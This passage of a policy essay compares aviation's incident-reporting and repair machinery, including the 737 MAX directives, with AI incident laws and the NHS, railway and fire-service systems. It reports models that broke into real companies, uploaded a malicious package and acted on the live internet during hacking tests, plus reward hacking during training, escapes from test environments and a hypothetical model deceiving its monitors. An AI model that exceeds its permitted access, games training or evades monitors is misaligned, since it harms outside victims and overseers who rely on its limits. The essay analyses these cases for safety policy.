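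I think the counterpoint is right about what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone outside the company would see the numbers. At Reagan, the data were in government systems and still went unused. An AI developer's logs are on its own servers, and its hours of use are a commercial secret. A body like MITRE could collect the figures in confidence and publish only industry-wide rates, but there are so few developers that each could subtract its own share and learn something about the others.

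Such a system would also miss agents that run on models anyone can download. The developers of those models have no logs of what other people do with them, so any published rate would cover only the agents that companies host themselves.

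## How findings become safety fixes

Reports, investigations and statistics prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. At Reagan airport, the FAA resisted the changes tower staff proposed. Aviation has several ways to turn a finding into a change, from a newsletter that pilots can ignore to an order that grounds an aircraft until its operator complies.

### From advice to orders

ASRS can only inform, and nobody has to reply to its alerts or to the "for your information" notices that NASA sends about less pressing matters. Since 1979 NASA has also published a free monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which reprints extracts from reports with the names removed. A pilot who reads how another crew misheard a clearance can be more careful on the next flight without waiting for a rule, though NASA can't tell how many pilots do this.

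The NTSB addresses its recommendations to whoever it thinks can prevent the next accident, such as the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer, but it cannot force them to comply. US law requires the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, with a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it rejects. The recommendations and answers are public. US law does not require companies to reply, but the EU requires everyone who receives a safety recommendation to respond within 90 days.

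The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but it has long said that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of them. The NTSB itself judges what counts as adoption, and the figure doesn't show how long adoption took. In December 1996, five months after a fuel tank on TWA Flight 800 exploded, the NTSB urged the FAA to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable. The FAA issued its final rule in July 2008.

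Sometimes a regulator has a decent reason to refuse a safety recommendation. The NTSB wanted every infant on an airliner to have a child seat, but the FAA declined in 2005 to require one. It argued that some parents would drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and that more children would then die on the roads. Investigators concentrate on individual accidents, so it makes sense for another body to weigh the side effects, provided it must explain its decisions publicly.

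Operators have no such choice with an airworthiness directive. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and the condition is likely to exist in others of the same design. The directive sets out the inspection, repair or manual change that operators must make, and the deadline. Flying without complying is illegal. The FAA usually invites comments first, but in an emergency it can act immediately. Its directives cover US-registered aircraft, and other countries generally adopt the directives of the country responsible for the design. An airline in Peru may have to replace a valve that has never given it trouble because one of the same design failed in Texas.

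### The Boeing 737 MAX

A directive can still require the wrong fix. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which shows how close the aircraft is to stalling. New software on the MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when the sensor reading was dangerously high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors and could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

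After take-off MCAS began pushing the nose down. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, the crew used switches to cut power to the motor that was moving the tail surface, then adjusted the surface by hand. They flew on to Jakarta with a false stall warning shaking the captain's controls. In the maintenance log the captain mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stall warning or the switches that had solved the problem.

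The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing about those switches. The same failure occurred, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. As at Dulles in 1974, one crew had already survived the hazard, but this time the people who most needed a full account received only part of one. Indonesia's investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the contributing factors.

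On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It gave operators three days to add a warning to their flight manuals that a faulty sensor could cause the nose to pitch down repeatedly, and to tell crews to use the cut-out switches if this happened. The directive didn't name MCAS and required no changes to the aircraft. The FAA described it as an interim measure while Boeing worked on new software.

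In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 30-to-45-year lifetime. That is about one every two or three years, which may be why officials thought the fleet could fly for the few months Boeing needed to make the correction. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the software, while the American and French investigators thought the crew's handling had also contributed. China, the EU and then the FAA grounded the MAX within three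 days. In November 2020 a directive let it fly again in the United States, but required software that compares both sensors and limits what MCAS can do.

All the institutions existed, and within days they had found the cause and warned every operator. The fix failed because it relied on crews to make up for a bad design in an emergency, and the check on the fix failed too. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing, in its original risk assessment, had tested pilots' reactions without the stall warning and other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. Testing ordinary crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding might have shown in November 2018 that the new instructions were not enough, and would have been a better basis for the decision than assuming that pilots would cope.

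### Who can order a fix for AI

The AI laws leave most of this work to the developer. The table compares each regime with US aviation.

| Regime | Who must propose a fix | Who can order one | Who checks it | Do other developers hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | NTSB recommends; manufacturers usually design the repair | FAA | FAA inspectors; NTSB follows up its recommendations | Yes, through public reports and directives |
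| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Developer, in its incident reports | European Commission, through the AI Office | Developer; AI Office if it chooses | No duty to tell them |
| EU, Article 73 | Provider, as part of its investigation | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | The same authority | The authority must tell the Commission, but not other companies |
| California | Nobody | Nobody under SB 53 | Nobody | Only through the anonymised annual report |
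| New York | Nobody, unless the new office's rules require it | Depends on the office's rules | Depends on the office's rules | Through annual reports |
| Federal guidance | Developer, voluntarily | Nobody | Developer, with outside auditors if it wants them | Voluntary publication |

The EU comes closest to having an airworthiness directive for AI. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern. It may hold talks with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. Signatories of the Code also commit to holding back or withdrawing a model if they judge its risks unacceptable.

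But each request goes to one provider. If the AI Office found the same weakness in five companies' tests, it would have to raise it with each one, whereas an airworthiness directive covers everyone who operates the design. Taking models off the market also does little about those not yet released, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

California has an indirect route from findings to fixes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own framework, so a lesson becomes enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. Competitors can also read the change, but the company decides whether to include the lesson.

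The voluntary federal guidance covers recovery in more detail than any of the laws. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists steps for operators to take before restarting agents, such as confirming that the monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or test resumes. These checks are sensible, but the company is judging its own repair. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, a 2024 paper, notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. None of the American schemes for AI includes such actions.

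### The same tester at four companies

Between April and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations while taking hacking tests all run by Irregular, an outside firm in Tel Aviv that tests models for security risks before release. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

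| Developer | When the breaches happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July, through its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Before 29 July | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Before 30 July, by Irregular's account | By early August | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Mid-September at the earliest |

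Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the site in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

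The other developers' cases were similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, and that Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents at other labs. A day later, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Claims Journal, 2026).

Google's model guessed a password to enter one company's systems and used login details it found online to enter two others, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the breaches publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* confirms that Irregular ran this test too.

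The cause is a little less settled than the tester's identity. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the affair to a single evaluation scenario, whose fictional company name matched a real domain. It says the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. That account fits the shared name, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the software package had nothing to do with the name. The common factor was the open internet connection, so if Irregular had changed only the name, models in the other scenarios could still have reached the internet.

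Irregular has not made this easy for outsiders to check. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Critics complained that Irregular's own published account left key questions unanswered, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that it did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular promised a white paper on good practice without saying when it would appear.

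### What an early warning could have prevented

Anthropic's first breach happened in April, but nobody noticed it for about three months, so nobody could warn others. If someone had noticed it at the time, a single message to Irregular could have been enough to get the connection closed before Google's test in May, without an industry-wide exchange.

Irregular says the breaches were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and because models routinely do suspicious things during hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity.

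The best evidence that warnings help is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's admission on 21 July that it had a role in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped its hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which had gone unnoticed for months. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

Earlier disclosure would therefore probably have led to earlier discovery. In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet from a test. If OpenAI had told other developers then, Anthropic might have searched its transcripts in June, and the victims could have changed their passwords weeks sooner. The warning would have come too late to prevent the April breaches, and probably Google's. Outsiders can't tell how many break-ins it would have stopped without exact dates for the OpenAI and Meta tests.

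A warning about open connections would not have prevented that summer's other test failure. On 25 July, a day after Anthropic identified its three incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a hacking test in which it deliberately gave models internet access. According to OpenAI, models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 19 cases, two of them by its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 was also involved.

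AISI thinks one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents what internet use was allowed. A warning that stressed clear instructions might have helped, but Anthropic did not publish that advice until 31 August. AISI detected the activity through its monitoring on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour.

#### Fixing the test or fixing the model

Since the incidents, Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests, as a source told Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

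- run tests in isolation without internet access by default, and verify this before each one
- let the model try to escape first, under close supervision
- confirm that each task is solvable
- state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be wrong
- monitor runs as they happen, and stop any that go out of bounds

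This is the summer's closest equivalent to an airworthiness directive. It binds only Anthropic's partners, through their dealings with Anthropic, but an outside tester that works for several developers would probably find it easier to adopt the same practices for all of them. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA recommended some of the same measures to the whole industry. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

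These measures all change the test. Anthropic also thinks its models showed motivated reasoning when they explained away signs that the targets were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. It suspects this came partly from reward hacking during training, which OpenAI also named as a factor in the Hugging Face breach.

To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment supports Anthropic's explanation, but Anthropic was testing its own theory, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. The experiment does not show that cheating in training caused the breaches in April.

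If Anthropic is right, better-sealed tests would resemble the MAX directive of November 2018, which required pilots to cope with faulty software. Sealing the tests was still the right first step, since it is quick and works regardless of the model's goals. But customers use the same models in unsealed environments. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so customers have some protection while the company works on training.

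### What developers tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already had a channel for sharing warnings. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The other two companies in its pilot are Amazon and Microsoft. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that members can share:

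- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, hacking and acting autonomously

Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum also designed the agreement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which matters when direct rivals exchange information.

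A tester's open internet connection doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because the flaw was in the test setup and not in a model. A member could have reported the behaviour as a worrying capability, but whether anyone did is not public. The Forum says that sharing in the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples or figures. Irregular and AISI were the two organisations that most needed advice on running tests, but they are not in the pilot, so they could not have received it directly. The Forum says it wants to include more developers and explore sharing with governments.

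The Forum is wary of turning this into a legal duty. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that companies will share less if what they tell each other can trigger an obligation to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* offers some support, finding that few systems serve both learning and accountability because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Aviation, though, combines voluntary reports from pilots with mandatory directives to airlines. The Forum's argument is a good reason to protect what companies tell each other, but it doesn't justify leaving the fix optional.

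Voluntary publication has also given other developers little to learn from. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent identified the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in alarming people about agents. However, its sample excludes an unknown number of incidents that companies kept quiet, and including them would presumably make the record look worse.

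### Publishing without helping attackers

Aviation can publish almost everything because a misprinted chart is of little use to someone who wants to cause a crash. But a published weakness in a computer system can help an attacker within hours, though how much it helps depends on the weakness.

In the Irregular tests, the models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and exposed login details. Describing these methods teaches attackers little, but naming the victims before they had repaired their systems could have invited more attacks. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts for this reason and promised to release a lightly redacted one about the software package. The Hugging Face breach was more sensitive, because OpenAI's agents had escaped through a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Security researchers usually report such flaws to the maker privately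 and publish them after a fixed period, often 90 days, which gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a deadline for doing so.

Weaknesses in the models themselves are the hardest case. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on competitors' models, and there may be no complete fix to wait for before sharing it. A closed channel like the Forum's is a better place for this information than a public bulletin, though developers outside the channel would remain exposed. Once developers have a defence, they can publish the lesson without the exact wording of the prompt.

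Security is a weak reason to withhold findings once the vulnerability is fixed. Google gave a different reason for not publishing, saying that its model had caused no damage and comparing the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. But companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to do this, and the three companies whose systems Google's model entered had not invited it.

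### Repair plans and follow-up

Policymakers could close several of these gaps at once. GovAI's September brief recommends requiring developers to plan fixes for failures, having someone check that they make the changes, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also called for better information-sharing requirements.

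Aviation's 90-day reply could provide the last part of GovAI's plan. An authority would send other developers a short notice of the lesson, without trade secrets or exploitable details, and each would have to state publicly whether it had the same problem and what it would do. A developer could refuse to make a change and give its reasons, as the FAA did over child seats. This seems better than ordering every company to make the same repair, because their systems differ and a regulator's technical instructions could be out of date within months.

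The burden of replying would be tolerable. If each of Manifold's 59 incidents had produced a separate notice, each developer would have had to write about four replies a month. In practice an authority would combine many notices, since one would have covered all four companies that used Irregular. A deadline of 90 days is probably too long for a fault as simple as an open connection, so the authority would need power to set a shorter one.

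The follow-up would have to test whether the repair works, because Lion Air's and Ethiopian's regulators could both have confirmed that the MAX warning was in the manual without learning whether it worked. To check Anthropic's new monitor, which is meant to block a model that tries to escape a test, an inspector could stage a few escape attempts and count how many it stops. The inspector should also look at how people respond to the alerts, because Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which left those exercises in use for too long.

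## Whether aviation's method works in other fields and for successive AI models

Other fields have been copying aviation's reporting systems for more than twenty years and have generally found it easier to collect reports than to learn from them. The AI laws risk the same problem because they also concentrate on collection. AI developers also replace their models so quickly that a lesson about one may soon be out of date, which is less of a problem for hospitals and railways.

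### Health care in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has made the largest attempt to apply aviation's method in another field. In 2000 a government expert group argued that the NHS had to move from a culture of blame to an open and fair one. According to *Organisational reporting and learning systems*, this led to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which opened in 2003. When *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* compared the NRLS with ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, the NRLS held over 4 million reports and ASRS about 1.25 million, although ASRS had started 27 years earlier.

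The numbers have grown since. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* counts 92,666 Welsh incidents, 1.2 percent of the NRLS total for that period, which implies about 7.7 million reports in four years. The NHS has now moved to a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), which received 804,069 incidents in the first three months of 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). That is about 30 times as many a month as ASRS received in 2023. Among incidents with a recorded degree of harm, 94.2 percent caused little or no physical harm, so the service collects the small events that the AI laws mostly leave out.

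The evidence that patients are safer as a result is weak. *A Safety-II Perspective* found little sign of improved care in long-term studies. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* notes that falls, medication errors, pressure ulcers and surgical complications recur year after year in many countries. Sehgal calls the effect of health care's reporting systems mixed. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), chaired by Penny Dash, found "relatively small improvements" for the considerable resources spent on safety.

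The reports may still have been useful. In 2008 the agency that then ran the NRLS warned kidney units about hydrogen peroxide in the water they used for dialysis, and a warning like that may well have saved lives. Harm is also harder to measure in a hospital than on an airliner, because patients are already ill and doctors can't always tell whether the illness or the treatment killed them, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. But if the system had transformed safety, there would probably be clearer evidence of it by now.

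#### Macrae's explanation

Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that health care misunderstood what it was copying from aviation. The NHS had hoped for an "orange wire" system, in which finding a defective wire in one aircraft leads the whole industry to check for it. Airlines could do this because they had investigated serious accidents for decades before building their reporting systems. Health care had no such history and, in Macrae's image, copied only the filing cabinets. British Airways had 47 of them in 1989, full of past investigations that were mostly of historic value.

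The table sets some of Macrae's contrasts beside the AI laws.

| Practice in aviation and similar industries | Common practice in health care | AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for serious, specific or surprising events | Invite any event that might bear on safety | Ask mainly for events that have already caused harm |
| Expect the first report to be incomplete, and investigate | Try to make the reports more accurate | EU: developer must find the cause. California: nobody has to |
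| Have a team independent of operations handle reports | Often send them to the reporter's own manager | Company decides what to tell the authority |
| Hold managers to account for improvements | Use the number of reports to monitor performance | Leave most repairs to the developer |

Macrae's second contrast makes California's one-paragraph reports look less bad. He argues that early reports are usually wrong, so a short one is good enough if it prompts an inquiry. In California, however, a short report does not have to lead to any follow-up. Longer reports would not fix that, though they would help where nobody else is going to investigate.

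NHS staff have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Reading each of the 804,069 incidents for five minutes would take about 67,000 hours, the full working time of roughly 150 people for that quarter. The Dash review estimates that NHS hospitals and other providers conduct up to 3,000 patient safety investigations a year. That is about one for every thousand incidents at the current rate of reporting, although they also carry out about 15,000 smaller reviews.

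In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice agreed that simply collecting more was not desirable. But they had found lessons in the reports they read and saw room to target particular groups of staff. Their work shows that large collections can be useful if skilled people study a manageable part of them.

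Macrae also objects to treating the number of reports as a measure of safety. NHS England gives the same warning, because a hospital with few reports may be bad at reporting. Acute hospital trusts recorded from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 occupied bed days, and the highest was probably not fourteen times as dangerous as the lowest. Yet *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* describes regulators examining these rates to assess hospitals. An AI authority that ranked developers by their number of reports would make the same mistake and punish the most open company.

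#### Too many recommendations

According to the Dash review, the NHS received more than 1,400 recommendations from 30 inquiries over 30 years on the subjects of one current inquiry alone, and over 450 from reviews of maternity care in five years. Most recommendations to the NHS had no estimate of cost or benefit. Imperial College London's *National State of Patient Safety 2024* (2024) also found that the system could not keep pace with the recommendations. An AI authority that sent developers a notice after every incident could create the same problem, so it would need to rank its lessons and withdraw old ones.

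#### An investigator modelled on aviation's

England's health system adopted aviation's approach to investigation much later than its approach to incident reporting. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in 2017 under a former chief inspector of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. In 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), with its own legal powers and a "safe space" that protects what witnesses say. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, a parliamentary transcript, Dr Benneyworth of HSSIB said there was "no doubt" that this protection improves safety, and that the lesson came from air accident investigators.

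The Dash review proposed moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals, and the government put the plan into a bill. HSSIB (2026) replied that keeping investigation separate from regulation was central to people's trust in it. In a debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, a critic of the plan pointed out that neither the aviation regulator nor the transport secretary can stop the AAIB from making recommendations.

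In October 2026 the government dropped its plan to transfer HSSIB's functions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet says the proposals preserve HSSIB's status in law. The dispute was more about trust than results, and the benefits of HSSIB's work are still hard to measure. The dispute suggests that a new AI investigator would need its own statute, since ministers looking for savings will be tempted to merge it with a regulator.

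### Railways and fire services

Britain's railways have a reporting system called CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System. It began in Scotland in 1996 with researchers at the University of Strathclyde, and spread to the whole national network after a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. A track worker who thinks a shift pattern is leaving people dangerously tired can contact CIRAS. Its staff write up the concern without the worker's name, send it to the company and pass the company's answer back. CIRAS handles far fewer reports than the NHS, but each one should get an answer from somebody who can act on it, which ASRS doesn't ask for.

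British rail travel then became very safe, with no passenger killed in a train accident between February 2007 and August 2020. The effect of CIRAS on this record is as hard to isolate as the effect of reporting in aviation, because by the end of 2005 the industry had also installed equipment that automatically brakes trains passing red signals, withdrawn its weakest carriages from the main lines and gained an independent accident investigator.

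The United States copied ASRS more closely. Its railway regulator set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) and had NASA run it, but NASA's good reputation was not enough to persuade companies that had no stake in the programme. Only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that some later left because they thought it ineffective.

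American firefighters have had more success with a system that no regulator backs. The International Association of Fire Chiefs launched its near-miss system, based on ASRS, in August 2005 after a pilot in 38 fire departments. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. A reviewer may contact the reporter once with questions and then deletes the contact details. Every week the system publishes a recent report with discussion questions and five similar reports from earlier years, which crews can use in training that evening.

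Firefighters were following established procedures in 80 percent of reported near misses, according to the reporting system's own statistics. The share among all near misses could be lower, because people may be more willing to report an event when they have broken no rule. Still, the figure suggests that many of the hazards lay in the procedures. After the first year, working groups recommended walking all the way round a building before going in, and adopting aviation's crew resource management. Like ASRS's reports, the firefighters' reports can't be used to calculate a rate, so they don't show whether fewer firefighters have died as a result.

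### What nine industries have in common

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Several conditions for useful reporting emerge from it:

- **A single goal.** An industry that wants both learning and accountability usually needs two systems.
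- **A recipient who cannot punish.** Regulators may also prefer not to hear about problems that make them look bad.
- **Support from the industry.** The FAA involved pilots and airlines early when it designed ASRS.
- **Legal protection.** In one survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.
- **A clear threshold.** When the rules on disclosing safety defects were vague, some carmakers simply told the regulator that their defects had nothing to do with safety.
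- **Follow-up.** Somebody has to investigate the reports, make changes and check them.

These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is not very strong. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so their comparison can show what established systems look like but not what would have happened without a given feature. They also did not weigh costs against benefits. Their remark that the ASRS model "has not succeeded elsewhere" rests on the American railroads, and the firefighters' system is at least a partial counterexample.

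The best measured benefit in the comparison comes from data breach reporting, which is very different from ASRS. Some US states require companies to report breaches to the state attorney general. One study found that these laws cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care to avoid breaches they would have to report. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches.

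California's and New York's AI laws resemble these breach laws more than ASRS, since they require companies to report their own failures to a state authority. They might therefore do some good through deterrence even if nobody learns from the reports. The effect would probably be smaller than that of the breach laws, though, because very few AI incidents meet the threshold and California keeps the reports confidential. The Hugging Face breach, which state officials judged the law did not cover, is a close parallel to the encryption loophole.

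| Field | Scale | What changed | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, England | 804,069 incidents in three months of 2026 | National warnings; a separate investigator | Weak, and the same harms recur |
| Railways, Britain | Far smaller | Companies answer individual concerns | Large improvement, but equipment and investigation improved too |
| Railways, United States | 23 of about 800 railroads | Little outside the members | Some members left because they saw none |
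| Fire services, United States | 38 departments in the pilot | Weekly training material; new procedures recommended | The reports can't measure it |
| Data breaches, US states | Companies covered by state law | Companies may take more care | Identity theft complaints down 10.1 percent |

### Do lessons expire with the model?

Some people doubt that AI could learn from incidents even if the institutions worked well. The argument goes like this:

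1. A lesson from an incident helps only while the thing it concerns is still in use.
2. Aircraft types fly for decades, but developers replace frontier models within months.
3. So by the time anyone has learned from an AI incident, the lesson will usually be useless.

The argument has some force. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack soon afterwards, so a finding about that model's peculiarities would have protected nobody. Lessons can also arrive too late. Suppose an incident happens on the day a company starts using a model. If the company takes 72 days to notice it, as Anthropic did with the false murder tip, an inquiry takes 60 days, and other developers have 90 days to respond, the lesson takes effect on day 222. It is then useful for 143 days if the model stays in use for a year, but arrives about 40 days too late if the company replaces the model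 after six months.

The first premise is false as stated, because lessons from an object often remain useful after it is retired. Airlines retired the Boeing 727 from passenger service years ago, but airliners still carry the ground proximity warnings that the FAA required after Flight 514. Designers also use the failures of one aircraft to improve the next.

AI developers can apply the lessons of an incident to later models more directly than aircraft makers can. An engineer can turn the incident into a test and run it thousands of times on each new model before release, long after the model involved is no longer in use. For the visa applications incident, the test could give a model a simulated browser in which the practice form fails to load and the real form is within reach. However, a model may learn to pass the known tests and still fail in a situation that nobody has thought of.

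The second premise is roughly true, but it exaggerates the contrast. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about nine months old when it sent the false tip, and nearly a year old when Anthropic found out. Models that anyone can download may stay in use for years after their developer has moved on, because nobody can recall the copies. A company also usually trains a new model with much the same methods and data as the previous one. And a long-lived aircraft type can change enough to make old experience misleading. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, but the software that caused the two 737 MAX crashes was new.

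The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that AI incidents stem mainly from the model, but the published accounts of the 2026 incidents list many other causes.

| Cause | Where it lies | Would it outlast the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring signs that a target or form was real | Model | Perhaps; new training may remove it |
| Taking on the goals of other agents | Model | Nobody knows yet |
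| Cheating to raise a score | Training methods | Probably, while companies train in similar ways |
| Impossible tasks with no acceptable way to give up | Test set-up | Yes, until someone changes the test |
| Instructions that were wrong about internet access or silent on its limits | Test set-up | Yes, until someone rewrites them |
| An internet connection left open | Access rights | Yes, until someone closes it |
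| Warnings that staff did not connect | Monitoring | Yes |
| Discovery weeks or months after the event | Detection | Yes |

At least five of the eight causes belong to the organisation. The best evidence that such causes don't depend on the model is that one outside tester's open connection led to break-ins by models from four different companies. Replacing any of those models with its successor would have left the connection open.

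The list is not a fair sample of causes, though. The companies supplied most of it themselves, and a developer may prefer to blame a contractor's test rather than the product it sells. Both the test and the model may also be at fault, since an open connection does no harm if the model stays within its limits, and a model that exceeds them does much less harm if it can't reach anything. Training methods are hard to classify because the company controls them but their effects appear in the model.

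A better objection is that organisational lessons can expire too. A network filter that contains one generation of agents may not contain the next, which could be better at getting round it. Advice to use a particular filter might last a year, while advice to let each new model try to escape under supervision before every series of tests should last much longer. Whoever writes up the lesson therefore has to choose the right level of detail.

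The argument from turnover is strongest when a new model has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked. If a future model could deceive its monitors in a new way, reports about its predecessors might give no warning. Aviation has been able to learn from accidents partly because each one harmed only people on board or nearby on the ground. If an AI failure might be catastrophic the first time it happens, developers would have to look for it before releasing the model, and incident reports can only supplement that work.

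For the more ordinary failures, the laws could require reports to cover the lasting causes directly. The firefighters' system sorts causes with a scheme the US Navy uses for aviation accidents. Its four levels are what people did, the conditions they worked in, how supervisors acted and what the organisation contributed. The system's working groups still wanted to add questions about procedures, supervisors' training and the organisation. An AI report could include who was supervising the test, what warnings they had already received and which decision gave the agent its access. California's form includes none of this. The EU's Code covers part of it by including failed safeguards.

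### Other differences from aviation

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so it is hard to hide who sent a report, and there will be little data for statistics. But the small number helps with the last step of the loop, because an authority could telephone every large developer in an afternoon. The NHS, by contrast, has to reach 6,235 general practices, of which only 9.2 percent recorded an incident in early 2026. Large numbers become a problem for AI too further down the supply chain, where many businesses and members of the public use the models and may see harm that the developer never hears about. Pesticide reporting may be a better model there than aviation. In the United States, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments feed information about pesticide injuries into a network of connected systems.

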